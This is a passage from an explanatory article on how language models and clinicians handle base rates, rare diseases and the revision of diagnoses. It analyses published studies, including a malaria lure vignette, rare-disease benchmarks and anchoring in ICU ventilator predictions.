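| Clinician participants | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The frontier models were almost perfect without the detail, better than the clinicians, but chose the lure about twice as often as clinicians did when the detail was included. Every model chose it more often than clinicians did on average, from 54% of the time for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google. GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, chose the lure 92.5% of the time, so the rate can fall quickly between versions.

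These rates are only approximate. Nadkarni and Omar ran Gemini 3.1 Pro twice with the same settings, and their totals imply that it chose the lure in about 85% of cases in one run and 67% in the other.

The clinicians' average also depends on who took part. In cases that included the detail, the 12 family doctors chose the lure 5% of the time, the 17 participants from Israel 13%, the 8 students 42% and the 26 participants from the United States 41%. These groups are small and overlap, and the data are interim. Leaving out the students lowers the clinicians' rate only to 25.0%, so the students do not explain the result.

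### How likely malaria is after a trip to Nigeria

Nadkarni and Omar argue that their comparison does not depend on how common any disease is, because only the detail differs between the two versions of a case. That is true for testing whether the detail had an effect, but not for judging whether the effect was too large. A trip to Nigeria is evidence of malaria, so a perfect reasoner would also raise the probability of malaria. Answering "malaria" is wrong only if a cold is still more likely given the trip.

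Doctors at a university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, tested 253 ill travellers for malaria in the emergency department. Of the 173 who had been in sub-Saharan Africa, 38 had it, or 22% (Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department*). Among all 253, respiratory symptoms had a likelihood ratio for malaria of 0.34, so a cough makes malaria less likely. Muscle pain had a ratio of 1.35. For a traveller from sub-Saharan Africa with both, the odds are

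(38 ÷ 135) × 0.34 × 1.35 = 0.13

which is a probability of about 11%. The calculation assumes that the two symptoms are independent.

The probability of malaria is very different in other groups of travellers. *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011* (Mendelson, Han and colleagues, 2014) covers patients seen at GeoSentinel, an international network of specialist travel clinics. Malaria was found in 1,809 of the 2,607 patients who had a feverish or systemic illness after visiting West Africa, and in 12 of the 579 who had one after visiting southern Africa. *Aetiology of fever in returning travellers and migrants* (2020) pooled studies of people returning from tropical and subtropical countries in general. The last column below shows the result of applying the Leuven likelihood ratios to each group.

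| Group of travellers | Share with malaria | Probability with a cough and muscle pain |
|---|---|---|
| Fever after any tropical or subtropical country, pooled studies | 22% | about 11% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, Leuven emergency department | 22% | about 11% |
| West Africa, travel clinics | 69% | about 51% |
| Southern Africa, travel clinics | 2% | about 1% |

The man in the vignette belongs to several groups, and the base rate depends on which one a doctor uses. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. "People with a cough" is too broad because it ignores the trip. "Travellers back from Africa" is also too broad, since malaria is much rarer after a visit to southern Africa than after a visit to West Africa. A narrower group usually fits the patient better, but its figures are less reliable because it contains fewer people. A base rate for travellers returning from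 West Africa already accounts for the trip, so the doctor should not raise the probability again because of it.

Where the patient seeks care also matters. People with a mild cold seldom go to a travel clinic, while doctors refer patients with suspected malaria there, so the 69% figure is far too high for a family doctor's patients. It is probably too high for fever in general. *Fever in returned travelers*, an earlier GeoSentinel study, counted fever with a respiratory illness separately from systemic illness, and a man with a cough might fall into that separate group. The Leuven figures may also be too high, because they include only patients whose doctors ordered a malaria test.

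Nadkarni and Omar set their cases in ordinary outpatient and urgent care, where this man's chance of having malaria is probably below 11%, so their answer is reasonable. In Leuven too, influenza alone accounted for 13 patients, while only about 5 of the 83 travellers with respiratory symptoms had malaria. But in a travel clinic, the lure could be the better answer. The description leaves out whether the man took tablets to prevent malaria. All 40 malaria patients in Leuven had either taken none or not taken them as prescribed.

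### Doctors who give travel too little weight

In the study, clinicians gave travel and similar details too much weight. Records of real malaria patients show that doctors can also give a patient's travel too little weight. CIDRAP's *1 in 4 US kids with travel-acquired malaria face delayed diagnosis* describes a review of 171 children treated at nine hospitals. In 26% of cases, the family had already contacted a health professional who did not consider malaria or did not test for it. In Leuven, 5 patients with malaria had seen a doctor before anyone considered the disease. One of them received paracetamol from a general practitioner and arrived at the hospital four days later with severe malaria that required intensive care.

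These records cannot show which mistake is more common, because they include only people who had malaria and therefore nobody who was wrongly suspected of it. They do show why 11% is a high probability for this disease. Desmet and colleagues advise doctors to rule out malaria in any ill patient with a relevant travel history, so a doctor who correctly thinks the man has a cold should still test his blood. Asking only for the most probable diagnosis cannot distinguish this doctor from one who forgot about malaria.

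### Who decided the correct answers

Physicians on the study team used prevalence data and clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. They revised or removed cases in which the memorable detail might have made the lure the most probable diagnosis. Nadkarni and Omar cite the 47 participants' choices as outside support for these answers, since participants chose the intended diagnosis 86.3% of the time when the detail was absent.

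That supports the intended answers to the easier version of each question. The version with the detail is the disputed one, and only 54.6% of participants' responses to it matched the intended answer. The detail may have misled participants, or some of the intended answers may be wrong, and the study has no independent reference for telling which. A reference range for each diagnosis, like those Morgan and colleagues drew up for their survey, would have provided one.

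No clinician outside the team answered the other 79 cases, and the models' results suggest that some of those are harder or more debatable. Without the vivid detail, the frontier models almost never chose the lure on the 21 cases that outside clinicians also answered, but they chose it 22.6% of the time across all 100. So on the other 79, they must have chosen the lure about 29% of the time and given the intended answer only about 56% of the time.

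### Quick answers from a list of four

Nadkarni and Omar switched off the models' reasoning so that all 22 would answer under the same conditions, but clinicians and patients who consult a frontier model will often have it switched on. Reasoning seems to have helped o1-preview with the stress test, so it might also lower these rates. The clinicians did not deliberate much either, taking a median of 7 seconds to answer correctly without the detail and 12 seconds to choose the lure with it.

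Reasoning does not always prevent this kind of mistake. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, assessed a patient with purplish discoloration who was taking a preventive antibiotic. The model concentrated on infections and Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with weak immunity, and did not consider the correct diagnosis, a return of the patient's earlier blood cancer. The paper labels only three passages, from two models, as availability bias, so it does not show how often this happens.

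Multiple-choice answers can also make a small difference in estimated probability look large. Suppose the trip to Nigeria leads a model to estimate a 45% chance of malaria and a 40% chance of a cold. The model will answer "malaria" nearly every time. A group of clinicians with the same average estimates would split, because some of them would think a cold was more likely. The gap between 59.4% and 27.8% therefore does not mean that the frontier models gave the detail twice as much weight.

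The list of options may be a hint. Examination questions seldom mention a trip to Nigeria without a reason, so a candidate who sees malaria among the options can guess that it is the intended answer. Models that have learned from many such questions might follow the same convention. If so, they would be good at picking the answer the examiner intended but poor at judging which disease the patient is likely to have. Clinicians have sat these examinations too, so the convention could also explain part of their error.

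Some evidence suggests a similar pattern outside examinations. *Integrating a host biomarker with a large language model* compared GPT-4 with three physicians who read the same limited records of real patients. In nine patients, GPT-4 diagnosed a lung infection more often than the physicians did. For six of them, the clinical notes did not mention an infection, but the chest X-ray report raised the possibility. GPT-4 may have given the wording of that report more weight than the physicians did, though six patients are too few to be sure.

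### Instructions about base rates and danger

Nadkarni and Omar also gave the models two other instructions. One told them to prioritise base rates and the whole picture. The other told them to act as a risk-averse clinician who wants to avoid missing a rare or serious disease. These are the frontier models' results on all 100 cases:

| Instruction | Chose the lure, without the detail | Chose the lure, with it | Correct, with the detail |
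|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Prioritise base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Avoid missing serious disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

The instruction about base rates made models choose the lure half as often. For Claude Opus 4.8, it removed the loss of accuracy; the model was right in 74.8% of cases without the detail and 75.0% with it. The models evidently had enough knowledge to answer many more cases correctly than they did at first.

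But the instruction revealed much of what the researchers were testing. It told the models not to treat "vivid details such as travel, animal exposure, family history, occupation" as decisive unless they materially changed the probability, and the researchers had added details of just those kinds. A model could improve by discounting anything on that list, without weighing base rates. In a real clinic, a model that did this might discount a trip that should prompt a malaria test. Cases in which the detail does make the rarer disease most probable would show whether a model was doing this, but the researchers had removed those cases from the set.

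### Caution, sound judgement or error

Two results suggest that the models did not choose the lure out of caution. Instructing them to avoid missing serious disease raised the frontier models' rate of choosing it by 23 percentage points, but the instruction should have changed little if they were already being cautious. Nadkarni and Omar also searched a sample of the models' explanations for certain kinds of wording. Under the neutral instruction, only 2.6% of explanations for cases with the detail mentioned risk, compared with 31.4% under the cautious instruction. A model's explanation may not reveal why it chose an answer, but the clinicians also rarely cited caution. When they chose the lure in a case with the detail, they said in 61% of responses that they had focused on a detail of the case and in 33% that they thought the lure most probable. Only 2 of 157 responses gave ruling out a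 serious disease as the reason.

Sound judgement can explain some of the models' choices of the lure, but not most of them. If the models were right to choose it in 84.9% of cases overall, the study's physicians would have to be wrong about the most probable diagnosis in more than four fifths of the cases, even after the doubtful ones were removed. Also, GPT-5.5 chose the lure in 54% of cases and Gemma 4 chose it in all of them, so at least one of the two was often wrong. The frontier models' rate is harder to judge, because a modest number of debatable answers and the multiple-choice format could explain a good part of the gap between these models and clinicians.

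Most of the weaker models' choices are therefore errors, in the same direction as clinicians' errors and more frequent. Amplification would produce this pattern, but the study did not examine training text, and the models could have learned the habit from either exam questions or clinicians' writing. Asking clinicians and models for percentages would at least show how large the error is. A model that put malaria at 0.1% without the trip and 10% with it would have raised the odds about 110-fold and still be close to the Leuven figure, while an estimate of 80% with the trip would be well above even the travel clinics' figure.

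## Recognising rare diseases

Most of the errors described so far have been overestimates. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and fail to consider a disease because it is rare.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. China's official catalogue uses a much stricter limit of 1 in 500,000 people or 1 in 10,000 newborns, according to *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*. Doctors have described more than 7,000 rare diseases, most of them genetic. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that together these diseases affect 3.5 to 5.9% of the population.

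Patients with rare diseases wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Much of the wait comes before they reach a specialist. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, studied the records of 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals. On average, clinicians there first recorded a suspicion of the correct disease 46 months after symptoms began, 40 of them before the patient arrived.

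### Why a late diagnosis may not be an error

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a patient develops several signs of it over time. The signs are independent, and each has a likelihood ratio of 20, the same as the positive test in the Harvard puzzle.

| Signs so far | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One | 0.2% |
| Two | 4% |
| Three | 44% |
| Four | 94% |

A doctor who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would still rank this disease below common illnesses after the first sign, and probably after the second. If the third sign takes five years to appear, the diagnosis will be five years late even though no one misjudged a probability. Early symptoms are usually weaker evidence than these signs, so the wait can be longer.

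Some delays do involve a mistake. A doctor who has never heard of a disease cannot raise its probability when the next sign appears, as a doctor who had put it at 0.2% would. Small probabilities also add up, so if 3.5 to 5.9% of people have some rare disease, a doctor can reasonably suspect that a patient has one before any particular disease is likely. Average delays do not show how much of the wait comes from missing evidence and how much from doctors not knowing about the disease or underestimating its probability.

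### Tests on patients with rare diseases

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison with doctors in *RareBench*. They gave 75 hospital cases, covering 16 rare diseases, to GPT-4 and to 50 specialists from 23 Chinese hospitals. Four specialists read each case.

| | Correct disease named first | Correct disease in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the hospital record | 45.3% | 80.0% |
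| Specialists, from memory | 40.7% | 48.1% |
| Specialists, with books and web search | 44.7% | 52.4% |

The specialists' figures rise little from the first column to the second, probably because many specialists listed only a few diseases. GPT-4's longer lists may partly explain its advantage in the second column. In a larger set of 2,185 patients, covering 421 rare diseases, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 32.3% of the time.

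Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, looked at an earlier stage of care, when a doctor has only talked to the patient. They used an expert system, a program built on rules written by doctors, to generate cases of 575 rare diseases. A language model then turned each case into a conversation. GPT-4o alone included the right disease among its five suggestions 56.8% of the time. Their system, RareScale, trains a small model on such conversations to give GPT-4o up to five rare diseases to consider, which raised the figure to 74.4%.

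When GPT-4o listed the rare candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 52.7%. If it had been rejecting the right diseases as too rare, asking for rare candidates should have helped. More likely, it often failed to connect the symptoms with the disease. RareScale's small model also had an advantage because it learned from the same expert system that generated the test cases.

Rare diseases are harder to recognise from real hospital notes. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 1,000 US hospital patients with a program that detects rare diseases, and medical students confirmed that 145 of the patients had at least one. Five open models received a list of each patient's symptoms and findings, 128 on average, and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, put the right disease first 20.3% of the time and in its top ten 40.1% of the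 time. Many of the findings may have come from the patients' other illnesses, which would make diagnosis harder. But the lists came from discharge summaries, so they could also include findings that a doctor would not have had at the start.

### Accuracy and confidence as diseases get rarer

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divided patients by how common their disease is. The researchers sampled 2,000 patients from a public collection of published genetic cases, gave each model a list of each patient's findings, and checked whether its first suggested diagnosis was correct. They compared the models with a simple program that matches findings to expert-compiled profiles of 8,553 diseases.

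| | Disease affects at least 1 in 100,000 | Disease is rarer than that |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Llama scored 4.6% on the rarest diseases, the best result among eight small models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better, but reasoning helped it less than the table suggests. With reasoning on, it returned no answer for some of the harder cases. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, the gain from reasoning was only 1.9 percentage points.

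A few well-known diseases make the drop in accuracy look larger. One of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disease that causes tumours on nerves, accounts for more than a third of the patients in the less rare group. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on that group fell from about 40% to about 10%, and the drop between the groups was roughly 2- to 6-fold instead of 9- to 25-fold.

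The small models were also badly overconfident about the rarest diseases. Even a perfect sense of when to be confident would not have made them reliable. If a model is right about 46 patients in 1,000 and a doctor accepts only its 100 most confident answers, at most 46 of those answers can be right:

highest possible accuracy = overall accuracy ÷ share of answers accepted

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is accurate enough to escape this limit.

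The matching program gives a more useful signal of confidence, which is the gap between its best and second-best scores. A patient with a long list of findings gets a high score for many diseases, so a high top score may only mean that the record is detailed. Subtracting the second-best score removes the part that the scores share. Among patients with the rarest diseases, the program named the right disease for 81% of the tenth with the widest gap, compared with 46% of the tenth with the highest top score. But none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings had a gap wide enough to be in the widest-gap tenth, and a patient at a first visit is likely to have few findings recorded.

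The program's accuracy is uncertain because some patient records and disease profiles come from the same publications. The 25.6% in the table is already partly corrected for this overlap, and a stricter correction lowers it to 5.2%.

### Dedicated systems and specialists

DeepRare, presented in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), combines language models with more than 40 specialised tools and up-to-date reference sources. An earlier version of the paper, *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025), reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct 57.2% of the time on average, 24 percentage points more than the next best method.

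DeepRare also did better than five physicians with at least ten years' experience. Its first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians, according to The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases*. *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* reports that DeepRare and the physicians received the same information on 163 cases, and that the comparison with other AI systems left out several newer models.

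The team that studied the 113 Beijing patients built RaDaR, a model trained on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones. Given full records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, RaDaR included the right disease among its five suggestions 66.9% of the time. DeepRare, which worked from standardised lists of findings, scored 35 percentage points lower. When RaDaR had only such lists, it scored 35.1%, close to DeepRare. Most of the difference therefore came from information that the lists left out.

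In a randomised trial, physicians diagnosed five cases each, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Access to RaDaR raised their accuracy by 21.4 percentage points. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the 113 patients' records, one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, it listed the final diagnosis among ten suggestions before clinicians first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was 1.9 months, which is short compared with a delay of 46 months. A doctor may also have thought of the disease without recording it.

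### False alarms in everyone else

All the patients in these tests had a rare disease, so a common diagnosis was always wrong and models were rewarded for guessing rare diseases. The tests also cannot show how often a model would diagnose a rare disease in patients who don't have one. MIMIC-RD could have helped to show this with the 777 patients in whom the program had found no rare disease, but it left them out. Some tests also told the model what kind of answer to give. RareBench's standard prompt told the model that it was a specialist in rare diseases, and MIMIC-RD asked for rare diseases only.

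Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a model flags 90% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. The model would score 90% on a test that included only patients with the disease. In a general population of one million, 100 people have the disease and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 people without it. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112.

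For half the flags to be correct, the model could flag only about 1 in 11,000 people without the disease. One true case in 112 flags might still be acceptable if the disease is treatable and the next step is a cheap blood test. It would be harder to justify if each flag led to genetic testing for the patient and relatives. A model that checked separately for 7,000 rare diseases, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, would raise about 70 false alarms per patient.

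RareBench included one task with 60 patients who had rare diseases and 467 who had common diseases that look similar. GPT-4's first suggestion was correct in 46.1% of these cases. The paper gives a single accuracy figure for both groups combined, so it does not show how often GPT-4 mistook a common disease for a rare one.

*RareLens* trained a model to estimate, from a first visit, whether a patient has any rare disease. On a test set in which 27% of patients had one, the model flagged 77.8% of them and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others, so 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease. If only 3.5 to 5.9% of patients had one, as in the general population, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that 30 to 43% of flagged patients had a rare disease.

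Even that may be too optimistic. The rare cases came largely from published reports and many of the others came from hospital notes, so the model may have partly learned to tell the two kinds of text apart.

In a separate comparison with 371 rare and 916 other cases, RareLens identified 78% of the rare cases, while 23 physicians working without it identified 37%. The published totals imply that RareLens also wrongly flagged at least 15% of patients without a rare disease, while the physicians wrongly flagged at most 8%. A flag from either RareLens or the physicians therefore multiplied the odds of a rare disease by about five. Part of RareLens's advantage in finding rare cases came from a lower threshold for flagging patients.

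### How common a disease is, or how often people write about it

A model could do worse on rarer diseases because its training text contains less about them, but correct reasoning would also lower its accuracy on them somewhat. Suppose two diseases cause identical symptoms and one is ten times as common as the other. A model that follows Bayes' rule will always choose the more common one, which is right for 10 patients in 11. On a test with equal numbers of both, that model would score 100% on the more common disease and 0% on the rarer one.

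The small models probably did worse on the rarest diseases because they lacked knowledge or failed to use it, rather than because they used base rates correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only somewhat more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on the less rare diseases but at least four times as accurate on the rarest, and a stronger model should be no worse at using base rates.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate how common a disease is from how much models have read about it. They could not measure the models' exposure to each disease, so they used the number of patients with the disease in their collection as a substitute. When they compared diseases with similar numbers of patients, the accuracy gap was almost unchanged, at 15.1 points instead of 15.9. A second method, which paired each less rare disease with a rarer one, gave a gap of 16.9 points but produced only 13 pairs.

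The number of patients is also a weak substitute for how much people write about a disease. A single contributor account entered 98.7% of the records, so the number may depend more on that contributor's choices. Jiang and colleagues accept that their checks do not isolate an effect of prevalence.

By contrast, a study using RareArena, a test set built from published case reports, found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer. The researchers linked accuracy to how often PubMed, a database of medical papers, mentions a disease. But RareArena includes only patients already described in publications, so a very rare disease could be well represented in it, and this study does not isolate the effect of prevalence either.

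Other results suggest that exposure to a disease in training matters a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model, MINT, that was right 47.6% of the time on diseases included in its specialised training and 7.0% of the time on other diseases. They also compare RareBench with MAC Medline, a set of published case reports. The best general models scored 32 to 46% on RareBench and 16 to 20% on MAC Medline. Prevalence alone cannot explain this difference, because about 30% of the diseases in each set affect fewer than one person in a million.

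Jiang and colleagues argue that models fail to use the evidence, since a simple program does well with the same findings. But the program can look up a profile of each disease, while a model has to produce one from memory. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, tested this by asking six models for the main features of 10,892 rare diseases. For the typical disease, fewer than 10% of the features in either the model's list or the expert-compiled one appeared in both as exact matches.

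Yet when Groza and colleagues put the models' lists into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by combining likelihood ratios, it ranked patients' diseases almost as well as it did with the expert lists. The models' own diagnoses were much worse. The models apparently store more information about rare diseases than they use in diagnosis, much as GPT-4 may have stored the accuracy of a stress test without applying it.

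LIRICAL performed well, but according to Jiang and colleagues, it gives every disease the same pretest probability and so ignores prevalence. This does little harm to its results on a test made only of rare cases, but in a general clinic it would be base-rate neglect.

### What doctors have seen and what models have read

Doctors learn to recognise diseases partly from their own patients. A family doctor with 2,000 patients has about a four in five chance of having no patient with a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Chen, Wang and colleagues say rare diseases are hard to diagnose largely because doctors have so little experience of them. A model may have been trained on hundreds of reports about a disease that most doctors never see. Its gaps should be in diseases that few people write about, even if some of those are relatively common.

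Models and clinicians would then tend to miss different rare diseases, so a model that misses one would not usually have inherited the error from clinicians. Clinicians' gaps could still affect a model indirectly, because doctors cannot write up a disease they fail to recognise.

There is little evidence on whether language models and specialists miss the same diseases. In RareBench, both GPT-4 and the specialists did well on children's diseases and poorly on heart diseases. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the children's records were more complete and that many heart diseases cause similar symptoms, so doctors need scans and other tests to tell them apart. The shared weakness may therefore come from the cases themselves.

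## Revising a diagnosis as evidence arrives

A doctor has to keep revising a diagnosis as evidence arrives, which may be every hour in intensive care or years apart in a rare disease. Anchoring means staying too close to an earlier estimate when new evidence arrives. Premature closure means settling on one diagnosis too early and no longer considering others. Estimates are coherent when someone's posttest probability follows, by Bayes' rule, from their own pretest probability and likelihood ratio. Coherent estimates can still be wrong, as when o1-preview raised its estimated probability of pneumonia from 70% to 94.9%.

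Clinicians don't always anchor on their first estimate. Practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey typically ignored a negative mammogram, which looks like anchoring, but they overreacted to a positive stress test. Premature closure is harder to identify from medical records. For example, the health professionals who missed malaria in the review of US children may have settled on another illness too early, or they may never have considered malaria.

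### Showing a model its own earlier estimate

If a hospital runs a model on the same patient several times a day, the model's last answer may become part of its next prompt. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how this affects accuracy. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator, and summarised each patient's condition at up to four points in the first 24 hours. At each point, a model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within the next 24 hours. From the second point on, it made two estimates, one from the patient's data alone and one with its previous assessment added.

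The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Adding the previous assessment made its estimate worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. For another 2,000 patients and a different outcome, the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the figures were 47% and 29%. Zeng and Zhang repeated the ventilator test with seven other open models. For all eight models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, estimates got worse more often than they got better. Among estimates whose accuracy changed, 60% got worse for Qwen3-8B, the most affected model, compared with 53% for the least affected.

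### Anchoring or a general rise

Anchoring would pull a new estimate towards the old one, whether the old one was higher or lower. But the previous assessment also raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 percentage points on average, and a general rise could produce the same loss of accuracy.

A higher estimate counts as better if the patient goes on a ventilator within 24 hours and as worse otherwise. More than half of the estimates were for patients who did not, because half the patients never needed a ventilator and some of the others needed one only later. If the average rise was the same in both groups, then

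change in average error = 9.5 × (share not ventilated within 24 hours − share ventilated)

The average error grew by 3.6 points, which is what the formula gives if 69% of patients were not ventilated within 24 hours. That share is plausible, so the rise in the estimates might alone explain the whole loss of accuracy. In that case, showing the model its previous assessment would still have made it less accurate, but not through anchoring. The assessment listed evidence for and against deterioration, and the worrying items may have pushed the estimates up.

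Qwen3-8B was also poor at the task to begin with. Its AUROC was about 0.54, which means that it gave a patient who later went on a ventilator a higher probability than one who did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Answering 50% for every patient would have produced a smaller average squared error. The earlier estimates of a model this weak contain little useful information, so the results may not apply to a model that predicts well.

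Half of the patients chosen for the study needed a ventilator, compared with about 7% of the stays that met its initial criteria for either group. A model that gave the low estimates appropriate for ordinary intensive-care patients would have looked inaccurate in this study. But a general rise in estimates would do more harm in an ordinary unit, where fewer patients need a ventilator.

### How much weight an earlier estimate deserves

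Another of Zeng and Zhang's experiments gives better evidence that the model depends on earlier estimates. They kept the patient's data fixed and gave the model an invented previous estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Moving it from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26 points on average. For blood pressure drugs, the rise was 24 points. The experiment works even if the model is inaccurate, because it only tests whether the model's answer changes while the patient's data stay the same.

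Some change in the final estimate could be correct. If the supplied figure were a sound pretest probability and all the patient's data were new, raising that figure from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (9 to 1) would multiply the final odds by 81 under Bayes' rule. A rise of 26 points is a much smaller change. Going from 37% to 63%, for instance, multiplies the odds by about three.

In this experiment, though, the earlier figure deserved little weight. The data summary covered the patient's whole stay in intensive care so far, which was 24 hours, so an earlier estimate would have been based mostly on data the model still had. The model was counting that evidence twice. An earlier estimate would deserve more weight if it came from a doctor's examination that the summary left out.

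Zeng and Zhang also report that misleading figures increased the average error by 26 points compared with helpful ones, which is the same result stated another way. They counted 90% as misleading for patients who did not go on a ventilator in time and 10% as misleading for those who did, so the gap in error must equal the gap between the two estimates.

### Worsening and improving patients

Zeng and Zhang then did the reverse, keeping the previous assessment fixed and inventing new measurements. The changes in Qwen3-8B's estimates were larger when patients got worse:

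| Change in breathing rate, oxygen saturation and oxygen supply | Patient gets worse | Patient improves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 breaths a minute, 2 points, 1 litre a minute | +16 points | −12 points |
| 8 breaths a minute, 4 points, 2 litres a minute | +31 points | −19 points |
| 14 breaths a minute, 7 points, 4 litres a minute | +45 points | −26 points |

The model revised its earlier estimate in the right direction in at least 87% of cases, and made larger revisions when the evidence was stronger. It did not change its estimate when it was told that no new measurements were available.

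The difference between the columns is harder to interpret because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the most the estimate could have moved in that direction. After this adjustment, the model reacted slightly more to improvement than to deterioration for the smallest change in measurements, but it still reacted more to deterioration for the two larger changes.

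This correction leaves out a similar limit on the measurements themselves. Oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, so a patient at 96% can fall by 7 points but rise by only 4. Zeng and Zhang kept the invented values within physiological limits, so some improvements must have been smaller than the matching deteriorations. Equal changes also do not always provide equal evidence. A fall from 96% to 89% is alarming, while a rise from 96% to 100% adds little information about a patient who was already close to normal. A good doctor would react more to the fall too. No clinicians estimated these patients' risks, so the study cannot show whether the model reacted more strongly than clinicians would.

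Warning Qwen3-8B about anchoring did not make its estimates more accurate. When told that its previous assessment might be wrong or out of date, the model moved its estimates slightly away from the earlier ones, but its average error grew by 0.4 points. This fits Wang and Redelmeier's finding that a general warning about cognitive biases barely reduced them.

Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule that kept the revised estimate only if several measurements had changed in the same direction as the revision. Among the kept estimates whose accuracy had changed, 47% were worse, down from 60%. But the rule kept the revised estimate in only 6% of cases. For this model, leaving the previous assessment out of the prompt was simpler, and the average error was no higher.

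### Revising too little or too much

A coin with an unknown bias makes a cleaner test, because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer after every flip. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

If a coin's bias is unknown and every value is equally likely at first, the chance of heads on the next flip after 8 heads in 10 is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 flips, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip after each. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, which resembles anchoring, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

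The larger models' error may come from how the question was asked. The researchers took the probability a model gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess for each flip is heads, so a model that had learned the bias perfectly could correctly give "heads" a probability near 100%. Asking for the bias as a percentage would avoid this problem.

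BayesBench also includes a medical task, in which a simulated patient describes symptoms over several turns and the model judges how urgent the case is. Some patients exaggerate or downplay their symptoms. Larger models were better at recognising how a patient communicates, but they did not reliably use this to judge urgency. They tended to rate moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes. Judgements were also worse when the model took part in the conversation than when it only read the same evidence. These cases have no exact Bayesian answer, and the models tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are old by late 2026 standards.

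### What one new fact should change

Medical schools test this kind of revision with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient and suggests a diagnosis, then adds one new fact. For example, it might suggest a clot in the lungs and then add that the patient has a swollen calf. The candidate rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis on a five-point scale, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and earns marks for agreeing with a panel of experts.

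In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave models 750 such questions and compared the results with those of 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that the published version covered ten models and that the best, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. Reasoning models did not reliably do better than others. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, while the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 scored 58.2% and 55.5%.

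Models gave the extreme ratings too often, especially reasoning models. About 30% of the questions added a fact that should not have changed the diagnosis, but the models treated it as important roughly 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. McCoy partly blames training that rewards confident, helpful answers. Practice on exam questions may be another cause, and may also explain the malaria answers.

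If the expert panel's standard is correct, clinicians mostly avoid this error, so models are unlikely to have inherited it from clinicians' judgement. That would fit Laubrock's finding, outside medicine, that most of the models he tested overreacted to base rates only after later training.

A script concordance test measures how closely a model agrees with a panel of doctors, which makes it a poor way to find errors that both share. If the panel's members, like the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey, thought that a negative mammogram does not change the probability of cancer, a model that correctly lowered that probability would score worse than one that had inherited the panel's error.

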